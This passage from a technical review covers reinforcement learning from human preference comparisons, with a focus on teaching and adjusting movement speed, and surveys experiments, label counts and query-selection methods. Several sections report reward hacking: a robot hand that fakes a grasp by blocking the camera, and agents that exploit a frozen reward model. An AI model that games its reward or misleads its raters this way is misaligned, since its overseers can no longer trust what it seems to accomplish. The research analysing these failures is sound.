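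OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same project, compares the backflip taught through human comparisons with one trained using a handwritten formula. The team spent two hours on the formula, which multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a weighted sum involving height and other quantities. It produced a backflip, but they found it much less elegant. The agent taught through comparisons accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience while a person gave the 900 answers.

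The post also describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be holding the object. The team fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help raters judge depth. Raters could similarly underestimate a character's speed if it moves towards or away from the camera, because less of its movement would be across the screen.

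### Where people beat the built-in reward, and where they failed

On Ant, a four-legged robot, the agent learned significantly better from human answers than from scripted ones. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to their instruction to prefer robots that stood upright, which gave the agent a useful intermediate goal. The built-in reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. Some of the credit therefore belongs to the researchers for their instruction. A scripted rater with the same priorities might have done just as well, but the researchers did not try one.

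In Enduro, human answers made up for the poor exploration of one algorithm, A3C, and were no longer necessary once a different algorithm replaced it. An agent scores by passing cars, which it rarely manages while it drives at random. Human raters tended to favour any progress towards passing, so the agent could learn from their answers early on, and it outperformed an A3C agent that learned from the real score. With 5,500 scripted answers instead of human ones, the A3C agent scored 0. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used another algorithm, DQN, and reached a score of about 1,600 with 6,800 scripted answers.

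In Qbert, a character hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks. With human answers, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to judge. Results from Ibarz and colleagues fit this explanation. Their human-trained reward model could not distinguish colouring one block from colouring two within a clip's length of play, but its scores followed the game score well over stretches 40 times as long. Their agent, which also learned from recordings of an expert, did about as well with human answers as with scripted ones.

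### Taking the method apart

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They used scripted raters for this, with 700 answers per robot task and 5,500 per game, and averaged the results of several runs.

Their standard system chose questions by disagreement sampling. It trained three copies of the reward model on different samples of the answers, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, and asked about the pairs on which the copies differed most. Random pairs worked better on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues later found no benefit from disagreement sampling and dropped it, and random pairs succeeded more often in Rahtz's early experiments. The experiments with scripted raters address whether smarter ways of choosing pairs reduce the number of answers needed.

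Switching from clips to single frames hurt the robots' performance. The team also tried replacing comparisons with the exact total reward of each clip. Comparisons worked much better on the robots, even though exact totals contain more information. This was probably because reward sizes varied widely, which made the totals hard for the network to predict. In the Atari games, where the team had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither comparisons nor totals were consistently better.

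Collecting all the human answers at the start of training sometimes produced a Pong agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so the same rally repeated endlessly. Clips from early in training show many lost points and few won ones, so the reward model presumably never learned to reward winning them. A reward model for speed could fail in the same way if its raters had compared only clips of stumbling and shuffling.

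### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons cannot help much if the agent never does anything worth choosing. Ibarz and colleagues therefore first trained the agent to imitate recordings of an expert game tester, using three to nine attempts per game, and then improved it through comparisons. In some versions, the program also created comparisons without asking anyone, by marking the expert's clips as better than clips from early in the agent's training.

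The experiments covered nine Atari games, using 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 human comparisons. At 750 comparisons an hour, the largest number takes about nine hours. Around 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, and adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that demand long exploration, training on comparisons alone achieved nothing.

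In Enduro, however, demonstrations made the agent worse because it imitated an expert whose average score was only 641 points, well below that of agents trained on comparisons alone. Demonstrations are useful for teaching speed only if the demonstrator can move at the right speed.

The Enduro reward model also gives evidence about learning speed, because the game awards points at a rate proportional to the car's speed. Two similar clips can differ by a single point, and the scripted rater always picked the higher one. The reward model failed to learn many of these distinctions, and its loss was more than four times the minimum possible. But it learned that crashes are bad, and its scores followed the game score closely enough for the agent to drive well. So a fast agent does not prove that the reward model can tell which of two nearly equal speeds is higher.

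#### Human answers against scripted answers

Ibarz and colleagues also gave the 6,800 and 3,400 questions to contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. Human answers were better than scripted ones only in Beamrider, about as good in most games, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Raters made mistakes on 5–10% of questions, but simulated mistakes at that rate did serious damage only in Montezuma's Revenge.

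Many of the remaining problems came from raters trying to help the agent. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which are not counted in the game score, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, which created "reward pits", situations that scored so well that the agent stayed in them and repeated itself. Raters have less room to coach the agent in this way when they are asked only about speed.

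#### Agents that exploited the reward model

In another test, the team took the reward model from a successful run, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The frozen model did not work significantly better in any game than one that was still being updated with new answers, and it worked much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The new agents found behaviour that the model scored highly but the game did not, so the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed.

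Part of the explanation is that the reward models often gave a reward at slightly the wrong moment, since they matched the true score better over long stretches of play than over short ones. An agent can exploit such an error by repeating whatever earns the misplaced reward. Speed should be less vulnerable to this problem because an agent earns reward for it continuously.

When raters kept answering during training, they saw exploits soon after they appeared and voted against them. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when raters had stopped answering. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) drew a warning about evaluation from this. Researchers usually judge a learned reward by the agent that trained alongside it, which can hide the reward's inability to train a new agent.

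### What later experiments changed

Agents can now learn such behaviours from far fewer comparisons. *PEBBLE* (2021) reported a Hopper backflip from 50 comparisons instead of 900, and a four-legged robot that waved a front leg after 200. Its agents begin by exploring without any task, so even the first clips show varied movements that a rater can tell apart. Whenever the reward model changes, the program rescores all the agent's past experience so that it stays useful.

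The same work gives a clearer example of people correcting a flaw that the built-in reward did not penalise. Trained with that reward, a two-legged robot called Walker earned top scores while using only one leg. After 200 human comparisons, it walked naturally on both legs.

Other findings from 2017 now look weaker, especially the finding that human answers work nearly as well as scripted ones. *Preference Transformer* (2023) used both kinds of answer to train agents from fixed sets of recordings. On one set of Hopper recordings, agents trained with the built-in reward scored 83, where 100 is expert level. Agents trained with the usual step-by-step reward model, which had learned from 500 human comparisons, scored only 12. Those trained with a transformer that gives some moments in a clip more weight than others scored 85. On similar recordings of Walker, the usual model did about as well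 as the built-in reward (72 compared with 73), but across the movement tasks overall it did worse with human answers than with scripted ones.

People and scripts often disagreed about which clip was better, and the paper attributes this to the scripts ignoring context, such as which way a robot is facing. Scripted answers do not always work better, though. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one existing method performed much worse with scripted answers than with human ones.

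A person's comparisons may disagree with a reward that the same person wrote. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, taught a drone to fly continuous vertical loops from 1,000 human comparisons of 1.25-second clips. Training and rating together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The rater had also written a reward for the task, which increased with speed around a circle up to a limit, with penalties for leaving the plane of the circle and for jerky commands. Excluding ties, the rater's choices agreed with this reward only 60.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for random choices. The drone still learned the loop and performed it outside the simulator.

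Merk and colleagues conclude that the formula misses qualities such as smoothness and timing. That is plausible, but the figure could also reflect an inconsistent rater, and they leave agreement between independent raters to future work. They also acknowledge that judgements depend on the viewpoint. The result is a reason not to treat "better flying" as a synonym for "faster flying", but it provides little evidence of how well the same person would have answered a plain question about speed.

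Whether answers must be collected throughout training depends on how the agent learns. *Preference Transformer* gathered all its answers in advance, and its agents still did almost as well on many tasks as agents trained with the built-in reward. They learned only from existing recordings and could not try anything new, so they had much less opportunity to find the reward model's mistakes than an agent that explores freely, as in Pong.

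It is less clear whether complex movements require a more complex reward model. *Preference Transformer* taught Hopper a double backflip from 300 comparisons, and the step-by-step model failed at it. But *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) achieved a double backflip with three small networks of the size used in 2017. Its raters chose between groups of clips, and the program turned those choices into 1,032 pairs in 34 minutes. This total can't be compared with the 900 answers for the original backflip, because one choice between groups produces several pairs.

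### Single runs and expert raters

In both the 2017 and the 2018 experiments, each result with human raters came from a single run, while the scripted results were averages of three or five runs. A small difference between people and scripts on one task could therefore be luck. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz describes repeating a run that had worked on a simple task, moving a dot to the centre of a square. The same settings succeeded in only one of three attempts. Rahtz also spent a couple of months on a fault that ruined training while the reward model's accuracy looked fine.

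*DIY RLHF a simple implementation for hands on experience* describes another small reproduction, by the software consultancy AE Studio. One user taught a cart to balance a pole in under 30 minutes. In Pong, the agent learned to defend only the lower half of the screen. The team expected more training to fix this but did not test it.

*Preference Transformer* averaged eight training runs that all used the same human answers. Averaging reduces the effect of chance in training, but it doesn't show how the result would change with another rater or other pairs of clips. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reused some of these answers, in sets of 100 or 500 pairs, so its agreement with the earlier work is not independent evidence about human raters.

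A better design collects new answers for each run. Kharyal and colleagues trained a separate reward model and agent from each participant's answers, although these were ratings rather than comparisons. They found that 50-step clips of Hopper were too short to judge, and settled on a maximum of 200 steps because much longer clips make reward learning harder. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) had five volunteers, none of whom rated the same run twice. The screen showed each clip's true total reward for volunteers to use when in doubt, so their answers were not based on the clips alone. Even so, in some comparisons most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total, because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect.

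The headline counts have a further limitation. For every behaviour in this table, a researcher on the project gave the answers.

| Behaviour | Comparisons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper backflip | 900 | Christiano and colleagues |
| Cheetah on one leg | 800 | Christiano and colleagues |
| Keeping pace in Enduro | About 1,300 | Christiano and colleagues |
| Hopper backflip | 50 | *PEBBLE* |
| Walker on both legs | 200 | *PEBBLE* |
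| Hopper double backflip | 300 | *Preference Transformer* |
| Drone loop | 1,000 | Merk and colleagues |

Such a rater knows how the algorithm learns, recognises early signs of progress, and can change what they reward when training goes wrong. The counts show that a well-informed person can teach the behaviour with that many answers, but not how many a stranger would need with only a written instruction, or how often the attempt would fail.

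*Preference Transformer* defends having authors judge the clips themselves on the grounds that control tasks need expert judgement and crowdworkers' answers can be noisy. The practice continues in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), for which one author judged all 148 pairs of clips of a simulated lunar lander without seeing any numbers. But expertise may not always be necessary. The contractors who worked for Ibarz and colleagues had no background in the field, yet in most games they taught the agent about as well as a scripted rater did.

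## Experiments that made speed an adjustable setting

Each agent that learned a backflip or a loop from comparisons could do only that one thing, and changing the goal would have required new comparisons. Relative Behavioral Attributes, by Guan and colleagues, and AlignDiff, by Dong and colleagues, instead collect property labels once and make speed an input that a user can change afterwards. A programmer could get the same control over speed from a written reward, but the learned version is also meant for properties without a formula, such as softness.

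### A reward that takes a target

Guan and colleagues' main version trains two networks. One learns to score the property from clips that the agent's builders have ranked by speed. It also takes the property's name as an input, so the same network can score speed, step length and softness.

To hold a chosen pace, the agent needs a reward for matching a target score. Guan and colleagues train another network that takes the target as an input and gives a reward at every step. They point out that a reward given only at the end of each attempt, based on how close its score came to the target, is usually hard to learn from.

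Training this reward network needs no further human answers. The program draws three clips at random from the collection and uses the speed score of one of them as the target, $z^*$. The other two have scores $z_1$ and $z_2$. The program labels clip 1 as preferred if

$$|z_1 - z^*| < |z_2 - z^*| - \xi$$

where $\xi$ is a small margin. If the target is 1.0 and the two clips score 0.8 and 2.5, the program prefers the slower one. If the two clips are about equally far from the target, it gives no label. With several properties, it measures the distance between whole lists of scores, so a clip has to match the target in step length and softness as well as speed.

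The reward network then learns from these artificial preferences in the usual way. Because the target changes from one triplet to the next, the network learns a family of rewards, one for each speed.

### Finding the pace by halving

The user can adjust the speed by asking for "more" or "less", without having to see a score. Suppose the speed scores in the collection run from −4 to 4. The system first shows the character moving at a score of 0. If the user asks for "more" speed, the wanted score must lie between 0 and 4, so the system tries 2. If the user then asks for "less", it tries 1. Each request halves the remaining range, so four requests narrow it to a sixteenth of its original size.

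This avoids the calibration problem of target scores, since nobody has to work out which score corresponds to a brisk walk. However, it works only within the range of the collection. If a user asks for a pace faster than any recorded clip, the system has no upper limit for the range it needs to halve.

### Small edits to the clip on the screen

Guan and colleagues also built a local version, which has no global scale of speed. Its reward network takes in the clip the user has just watched, a property and a direction, such as "speed, more". It gives high reward to behaviour that differs from the clip by the smallest noticeable change in that direction and is otherwise the same.

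The builders train the network on pairs of clips in which one is a slightly faster version of the other. The network learns to score the faster clip above clips drawn at random from the collection, most of which differ from the slower clip by too much, by too little or in the wrong property.

The local version lets builders keep adding properties, whereas the global version needs a fixed list of them. But the local version can move towards a distant target only in small steps. Its training pairs are also harder to collect, because someone has to find two clips that differ slightly in one respect and decide what counts as a slight difference.

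### What the corrections cost

Guan and colleagues tested both versions in four simulated domains with nine properties in total. Two domains included speed as a property. One was a robot arm that lifts objects (speed and unsteadiness), and the other was a snake that moves by folding and stretching (speed, width of bend and compression). The remaining two were a two-legged walker (step size and softness) and a car changing lanes (sharpness of steering and distance to the car behind).

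In each domain, the researchers drew 20 target behaviours that were not in the collection. An attempt succeeded if every property came close enough to its target within 500 answers. The tolerance divided each property's range into roughly five to ten bands. The baseline was the usual preference method, which had to learn a new reward from comparisons for every target.

| Domain | Global version | Local version | Preference baseline |
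|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 100%, 2.8 corrections | 70%, 12.2 corrections | 60%, 160 comparisons |
| Snake | 85%, 4.2 corrections | 55%, 6.5 corrections | 5%, no average given |
| Walker | 100%, 3.8 corrections | 95%, 5.5 corrections | 100%, 85 comparisons |
| Lane change | 95%, 4.0 corrections | 70%, 7.1 corrections | 100%, 162 comparisons |

The percentages are success rates, and the averages count only successes, which makes methods that fail often look better than they are. The global version took three or four corrections, about as many as expected if each one halves the range, since cutting a range to between a fifth and a tenth of its size takes two to four halvings. When the team made the tolerance five to ten times tighter, successful searches took about three or four more corrections, which also fits halving. But success rates fell to 55–80% for the global version, 25–45% for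 the local version and 5–35% for the baseline.

The global version saves each user many answers, but its builders have to do the labelling first. Guan and colleagues found that it needed about 200 labelled clips, and the orderings among them, to learn two properties. A full ordering takes at least about 1,245 comparisons, so two properties would take roughly 2,500. In the lane-change domain, each user then saves about 158 answers, so the total saved would match the labelling effort after 16 users. For the walker, it would take about 31. A partial ordering might well be enough and would need fewer comparisons. For a single designer who wants a single pace, the ordinary preference method could still require less labelling.

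#### Synthetic clips and simulated users

The test is more controlled than any real use would be. Guan and colleagues generated all the clips, either from hand-coded motions or from agents trained with elaborate written rewards and constraints, so the clips were certain to vary in the relevant properties. They report no human participants. For the walker, they state that the simulated feedback measured softness by foot speed, including speed at landing.

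The agent also did not learn a new policy after each correction. Dong and colleagues note from the published code that the system generated a large batch of runs with the same policies and scripts that had produced the collection, then showed the run that the reward scored highest. The baseline had the same help. The experiment therefore shows that the reward can pick out a requested pace from existing motions, but not whether an agent trained from scratch on that reward would reach the pace or find a way to exploit the reward.

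#### Failures at the extremes

Both versions failed more often when the target was near the end of a range, such as very soft or very reckless movement. In one failure on the walker, the system raised the target for step size from 18.51 to 18.62, but the steps did not get longer, so the halving search got stuck. The local version sometimes reproduced the clip it was supposed to edit, for example when the user wanted softer movement from a walker that was already taking very long steps.

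Guan and colleagues traced the global version's failures to the reward network. The property scores still rose with the true measurements at both ends of the range, but the reward did not produce behaviour that matched the requested scores. They find this unsurprising, because the score network has to learn only one ordering per property, while the reward network has to learn a different ordering for every possible target. The cap of 20 on scores may also contribute, because the clips with the longest steps could all have scores just below it.

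Another experiment used no property labels and left a network to discover how clips differ. The network grouped clips that looked alike but did not arrange them in any meaningful order, so someone still has to tell the system what "faster" means.

### AlignDiff: planning motion to order

Dong and colleagues object that an agent trained on a target-conditioned reward needs more training whenever the user's wishes change. Their system can change pace mid-run. It also starts from property labels, but replaces the reward and the trained policy with a model that plans movements.

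One hundred crowdworkers gave 4,000 labels for each of three simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker and a three-dimensional Humanoid. Each worker labelled 120 pairs of clips, with each clip about three seconds long. For every pair, the worker answered a separate question about each property, choosing the left clip, the right clip or "equal". The five properties for Walker were speed, stride, torso height, preference for one leg, and how human the movement looked.

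The instructions defined speed by the distance the robot moved to the right, which is a fair measure when all clips are equally long. They defined stride as the maximum distance between the feet, but workers were also told to mark a clip as weaker if the robot fell, shook or stood unsteadily. The stride labels therefore partly reflect whether the robot was in control.

A transformer learned from these answers to give every clip a strength for each property, rescaled from 0 for the weakest in the collection to 1 for the strongest. The program then labelled millions of steps of recorded movement with strengths and used these recordings to train a diffusion model, a kind of network best known for generating images. The network learned to predict random noise added to the recorded movements. After training, it can generate a new movement by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step.

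The requested strengths steer this process. A request also includes which properties matter, because a speed of 0 means "as slow as possible", not "any speed will do". At each step the system generates several continuations from the robot's current position, scores them with the transformer, and picks the one whose strengths are closest to the request. It carries out only the first action, then plans again.

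In one test, Dong and colleagues changed the requested speed and torso height of Walker three times during an 800-step run and measured its actual speed and height. AlignDiff followed the changes quickly and accurately, while three other methods drifted away from the requested values. This is good evidence that the speed setting controls physical speed, at least on a robot whose recordings cover a wide range of speeds. A person could also steer Walker across gaps and past obstacles it had never encountered, by adjusting its speed, height and stride.

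The planning is slow. With the standard ten rounds of noise removal, each action took 0.29 seconds to compute. Five rounds halved the time with little loss of accuracy, and three cut it to 0.09 seconds with a clearer loss. A game that runs at 30 frames a second has only 0.033 seconds for each frame.

#### "Faster" and "slower" in AlignDiff

AlignDiff also accepts spoken-style requests such as "Please move faster", which it matches to the nearest sentence in a stored list. "Faster" moves the requested speed halfway to 1, and "slower" cuts it in half. Unlike Guan and colleagues' halving search, this rule does not use earlier answers. Suppose a user wants 0.6 and starts at 0.5. If the user answers accurately each time, the requested speed goes to 0.75, 0.375, 0.69 and 0.34, and eventually alternates between about two thirds and one third. The halving search would go from 0.5 to 0.75, 0.625,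 0.56 and 0.59. This weakness affects only the language interface, which Dong and colleagues themselves call relatively simple, and users can also enter the number directly.

### Why people and the scoring model disagreed

To test whether people could see the difference between settings, Dong and colleagues recorded three five-second videos, one each with a property set to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. They shuffled the videos and asked evaluators to rank them by how strongly they showed the property. 424 people filled in 2,160 questionnaires covering AlignDiff and three competing methods. Dong and colleagues trained each method once on human labels and once on labels that a script generated from the simulator's measurements.

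People put sets of three AlignDiff videos in the correct order 85% of the time when AlignDiff had learned from human labels and 74% when it had learned from scripted ones. The best competing method reached 25% with human labels and 38% with scripted ones. Random ordering would be correct one time in six.

The ranking of the two kinds of label reversed under AlignDiff's own scoring model. Dong and colleagues requested random strengths, used that model to score the robot's behaviour, and summarised how often the error was small, so a higher number is better.

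| Robot | Sorted correctly, scripted labels | Sorted correctly, human labels | Model's measure, scripted labels | Model's measure, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 85% | 95% | 0.628 | 0.485 |
| Walker | 70% | 94% | 0.621 | 0.597 |
| Humanoid | 66% | 66% | 0.327 | 0.313 |
| Average | 74% | 85% | 0.525 | 0.465 |

The reversal need not be a contradiction, because the model's measure cannot show which agent moved more nearly as requested. Each agent was graded by a scoring model trained on the same kind of labels as the agent, so the two columns are not directly comparable. A high number shows that the planner and its own scoring model agree. Dong and colleagues suggest that scripted labels did slightly better here because they contain no noise, which would make such agreement easier. The scripted agent also seems to have had more labels than the 4,000 human ones, since its Hopper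 result is identical to the one reported for 10,000 scripted labels.

The two tests can also give different results when an agent exaggerates the differences a user requests. If the user requests 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and the robot delivers 0, 0.5 and 1, the model's measure counts two errors, but people will find the videos easier to sort.

None of this explains why human labels helped people sort the videos, but the "equal" answers might. Workers could call two clips equal when they saw no difference, which pulls their scores together. A script can separate clips by differences that nobody would notice, and the scoring model may then use part of its 0-to-1 scale for those differences. If so, equal steps would look more even to a viewer on the human-trained scale than on the script-trained one. Dong and colleagues did not test this, and say only that human labels supply an intuition that scripted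 labels lack.

The advantage probably doesn't come from speed. On Walker, workers' answers about speed agreed with the simulator 97% of the time, excluding "equal" answers, so the two kinds of label put clips in nearly the same order. Stride is a more likely source, because only the workers marked a robot down for stumbling. Dong and colleagues state that human labels produce more distinct behaviour even for measurable properties such as speed, but their sorting results combine speed with the other properties. They also give no measure of how much the results would vary if the agents were retrained.

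### How many labels AlignDiff needed

Dong and colleagues varied the number of labels on Hopper, whose properties are speed and jump height. All the labels were scripted.

| Scripted labels | Model's measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.628 | – |
| 2,000 | 0.621 | −1.1% |
| 500 | 0.526 | −16.2% |

Four fifths of the labels therefore made almost no difference. The agent trained with 500 labels still scored higher than the human-trained agent's 0.485, but the two scores used different measures and can't be compared. No one sorted videos from the agents trained on fewer labels, so it is unknown whether people would have noticed the drop at 500.

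A smaller experiment used human labels from Walker and tested only the scoring model. After training on 3,200 labels, the model correctly predicted workers' answers about speed 92.5% of the time on 800 labels not used in training. With only 800 training labels, its accuracy was 91.8%. The same reduction in training labels lowered its accuracy on how human the movement looked from 87.6% to 79.3%. Speed seems to need about the fewest labels of any property, and a number that is ample for speed may be too small for style.

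Results depend on the recordings as well as the labels. AlignDiff's score on the model's measure fell from 0.634 to 0.559 when random movement made up 20% of the Walker collection, and to 0.384 when it made up 50%.

### AlignDiff against Relative Behavioral Attributes

Dong and colleagues also compared the two approaches on Walker with scripted labels. On the model's measure, a reconstruction of Guan and colleagues' method, which searched the 32 policies that had produced the recordings for the best next action, scored 0.293. An improved version, in which a single policy learned from a target-conditioned reward, scored 0.445, and AlignDiff scored 0.621.

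The comparison favours AlignDiff's way of working. Each run began from a random position, and the policies in the library behaved erratically outside the motion they had been trained for. Guan and colleagues designed their system for choosing how a whole movement should look, with corrections between showings, and not for switching partway through a movement. The result for the improved version is more informative, because it suggests that a target-conditioned reward is harder to learn from than a plan that can be checked against the request before the robot moves. This agrees with Guan and colleagues' finding that their reward network was the weak part.

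### Users who want different speeds

Pooling property labels is harmless even when users want different speeds, since each user can pick a different target, but pooling those users' preference labels can cause problems.

Suppose half the people in a group want a character to move at 2 m/s and half want 4 m/s, and each person's score for a clip falls by 1.5 for every metre per second away from the speed they want. Given a 2 m/s clip and a 3 m/s clip, a person who wants 2 will choose the 2 m/s clip with probability 0.82, and a person who wants 4 will choose it with probability 0.18. Across the group, each clip is chosen half the time. The same happens for 3 against 4 and for 2 against 4, so a reward model trained on the pooled answers will score every speed from 2 to 4 equally. Training the agent on that reward then won't favour any speed within that range.

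If 60% of the group want 2 m/s, the pooled answers favour 2 m/s over 3 m/s by 56% to 44%, and 3 m/s over 4 m/s by the same margin. The learned score therefore peaks at 2 m/s. An agent that maximises it will go at that speed however narrow the majority is, with no adjustment towards what the other 40% of users asked for.

#### Grouping similar users

A separate reward model for each user would have to learn from only one person's answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, instead propose PREC, which sorts users into a few groups and trains one reward model and one policy for each group. They argue that a few policies are also easier to validate for safety than one for every customer.

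PREC first trains a network on everyone's recordings, without labels, to predict how the robot's state will change. All groups of users share the resulting description of movement, which labelling mistakes cannot distort. PREC then assigns each user to the group whose reward model best fits their answers, retrains each group's model on its members' answers, and repeats both steps. Users outside a group still count for 5% in its training, which keeps a very small group's model from overfitting to a few odd labels.

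The users were 30 scripts, each of which labelled single clips "good" or "bad" instead of comparing two. On two of the four robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, one of their three criteria was how well the robot held a target speed. The users had the same target speed but weighted this criterion differently against the other two, posture and direction. With 50 to 100 labels per user, versions with three or five groups generally worked better for users than a single pooled model or separate models.

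The best choice depends on how many labels each user gives. In a test on Hopper, where speed was not among the properties, grouping did much better than separate models or the pooled model at 10 to 50 labels per user. At 500 labels, separate models gave the highest average satisfaction. The pooled model served the worst-off users relatively well when labels were few, but became much worse for them as the number rose from 100 to 500 and added more conflicting answers.

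#### Accurate reward models, unreachable speeds

More labels do not solve everything. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, gave every user a separate reward model that ranked at least 90% of unseen pairs correctly, and found that agents still failed many of the users who wanted high speeds. Their users were scripts that each wanted a particular speed, and in some tests a particular energy use or height as well. A user's satisfaction at speed $v$ had the form

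$$e^{-\left(\frac{v - c}{\eta}\right)^2 / b}$$

where $c$ is the wanted speed and $\eta$ and $b$ set how quickly satisfaction falls away. It is 1 at the wanted speed and close to 0 far from it.

That shape causes trouble early in training, when the agent barely moves. Its speed is so far from a target of 5 that going slightly faster or slower hardly changes its reward, which gives it little signal about how to improve. On HalfCheetah, satisfaction at a target speed of 5 stayed at 0.001 even after the team increased training from 400,000 steps to 3.2 million. A bonus for exploring helped but did not solve the problem. A plain "faster is better" score would avoid it because any extra speed would earn more.

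Kim and Choi's solution, CurriPO, uses policies trained for the slower users as starting points for training the others. It trains an agent for one user, saves the policy, and tests every saved policy against every user's reward model. It then considers the users for whom some saved policy already does reasonably well, picks the one served worst, and trains for that user starting from that policy. A penalty keeps the policy from changing too much at each stage. In the end, each user gets the saved policy that their own reward model scores highest.

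With 100 users who differed only in speed, average satisfaction on HalfCheetah was 0.51, compared with 0.35 for training each user's agent separately. On Hopper it was 0.42, compared with 0.31. Training took an average of 1.6 hours across the tests, instead of 22. The order of the stages was essential. When the team shuffled the intermediate users leading to a target of 5, satisfaction dropped from 0.45 to 0.13.

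With an average of 0.51, many users still get a pace some way from the one they wanted. A simpler method may also work for speed alone. All these users would agree about which clip is faster, so their answers could train one shared property score, and a designer could raise the target in steps from slow to fast. Kim and Choi did not compare their method with this simpler one.

#### Carrying preferences to a new task

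Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, reuse human comparisons across tasks instead of across users. Their system learns from 100 comparisons on each of a few source tasks, then trains an agent on a new task without any comparisons for that task. In the case most relevant to speed, the new task was Walker walking, and the comparisons came from the Walker standing and Walker running tasks.

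The system describes each labelled pair by the difference between its two clips, in a form meant to leave out details specific to the task. When the agent produces new pairs of walking clips, the system finds labelled pairs with a similar difference and reuses their labels, giving less weight to doubtful matches. The agent also starts with the reward model from the source tasks.

Across eight tasks, mostly for robot arms, Wang and colleagues report that this method matched or beat agents trained on error-free scripted answers for the new task itself. Walking was among the cases where the safeguards against doubtful matches mattered most. They attribute this to the examples of standing and running, which include little of the gait in between. The labels came from graduate students and staff, and the system treats them as one shared set of preferences, so it could not have distinguished between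 people who wanted different walking speeds.

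## Experiments with scripted raters on the number and choice of comparisons

Most studies of label efficiency, meaning how much an agent learns from a given number of answers, use scripted raters because people are too slow. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on ten robot-arm tasks, with 10 or 15 runs per task and a limit of 500 to 10,000 answers per run. The study's own method alone needed as many as 365,000 answers, which would take a person about 500 hours at five seconds each, and the study also tested three rival methods. Scripted raters also apply the same standard to every method.

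### Scripted raters that make mistakes

The simplest scripted rater always picks the clip with more reward, however small the difference. No person can do that. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, therefore built a benchmark around a scripted rater with adjustable weaknesses. It handles each pair in four steps:

1. If neither clip earns enough reward to be worth judging, it skips the pair.
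2. If the two totals are nearly equal, it calls a tie.
3. Otherwise it picks a clip with the Bradley–Terry probability, using a rationality constant $\beta$ and a weighted total for each clip.
4. It reverses its answer with probability $\epsilon$.

The weighted total for a clip of $H$ steps is

$$W = \gamma^{H-1} r_1 + \gamma^{H-2} r_2 + \dots + \gamma\, r_{H-1} + r_H$$

With $\gamma = 1$, every step counts equally. The short-sighted version uses $\gamma = 0.9$, which gives later steps more weight. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight, so a runner who speeds up scores higher than one who covers the same distance but slows down.

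The constants $\beta$ and $\epsilon$ produce different kinds of error. With $\beta = 1$, the rater picks a clip that is one point ahead 73% of the time and one that is five points ahead 99% of the time, so it errs mainly on close pairs. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, it gets one pair in ten wrong even when the difference is obvious.

Lee and colleagues gave the scripted rater one weakness at a time and tested two learning methods, *PEBBLE* and an updated version of the 2017 method. They used four tasks, walking on two legs, walking on four legs, and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods learned fairly well when the answers were correct, but often did poorly when the rater could give wrong ones. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review, makes the stronger claim that the methods do well only when the rater makes no errors. Later work on noisy answers, such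 as *RIME* (2024), uses the same set of scripted raters.

A rater who errs at random on 10% of pairs supplies at most 0.53 bits of information per comparison instead of one, so matching an error-free rater takes nearly twice as many comparisons, even if the learning method handles the errors perfectly. The number of comparisons needed with an error-free scripted rater is therefore best read as a lower limit for people.

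Ties and skips had the opposite effect. On the four-legged robot, raters that could declare a tie or skip a pair were more useful than one that answered every pair perfectly. Lee and colleagues do not explain why, but a forced choice between two almost equal clips makes the reward model score them differently, and it may do so based on an irrelevant difference. This is a good reason for designers to include a tie button.

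### Choosing which pairs to show

The simplest way to choose pairs of clips is at random from everything the agent has done so far. Smarter methods try to find the pairs whose answers will change the reward model most. Identifying those pairs exactly is impractical, because the program would have to work out how the agent would behave after every possible answer, so these methods all approximate.

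#### Disagreement and uncertainty

Disagreement sampling selects the pairs on which several copies of the reward model differ most. *PEBBLE* also tried an entropy rule, which selects the pairs whose predicted answer is closest to 50:50. If three copies all predict a 0.5 probability that the rater will pick the first clip, the pair ranks high under the entropy rule but low under disagreement sampling. The copies may have correctly learned that the two clips are equally fast, in which case the rater's answer would add no information.

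Disagreement sampling had mixed results in the 2017 and 2018 experiments, and the entropy rule can perform very badly. When Nabail and colleagues used the entropy rule to teach a robot arm to open a door, the arm's success rate averaged 0.1% over training, compared with about 70% under their own rule.

Both rules may reduce the number of answers needed by less with human raters than with a perfect script. They favour the pairs that are hardest for the model, which often show nearly equal speeds, and people make the most mistakes on these pairs.

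#### Pairs near the agent's current behaviour

Old clips may show behaviour that the agent has since abandoned. Once a character can walk, another comparison of two clips of it lying on the floor won't help it much. A method called QPA therefore chooses pairs of clips close to the agent's current behaviour.

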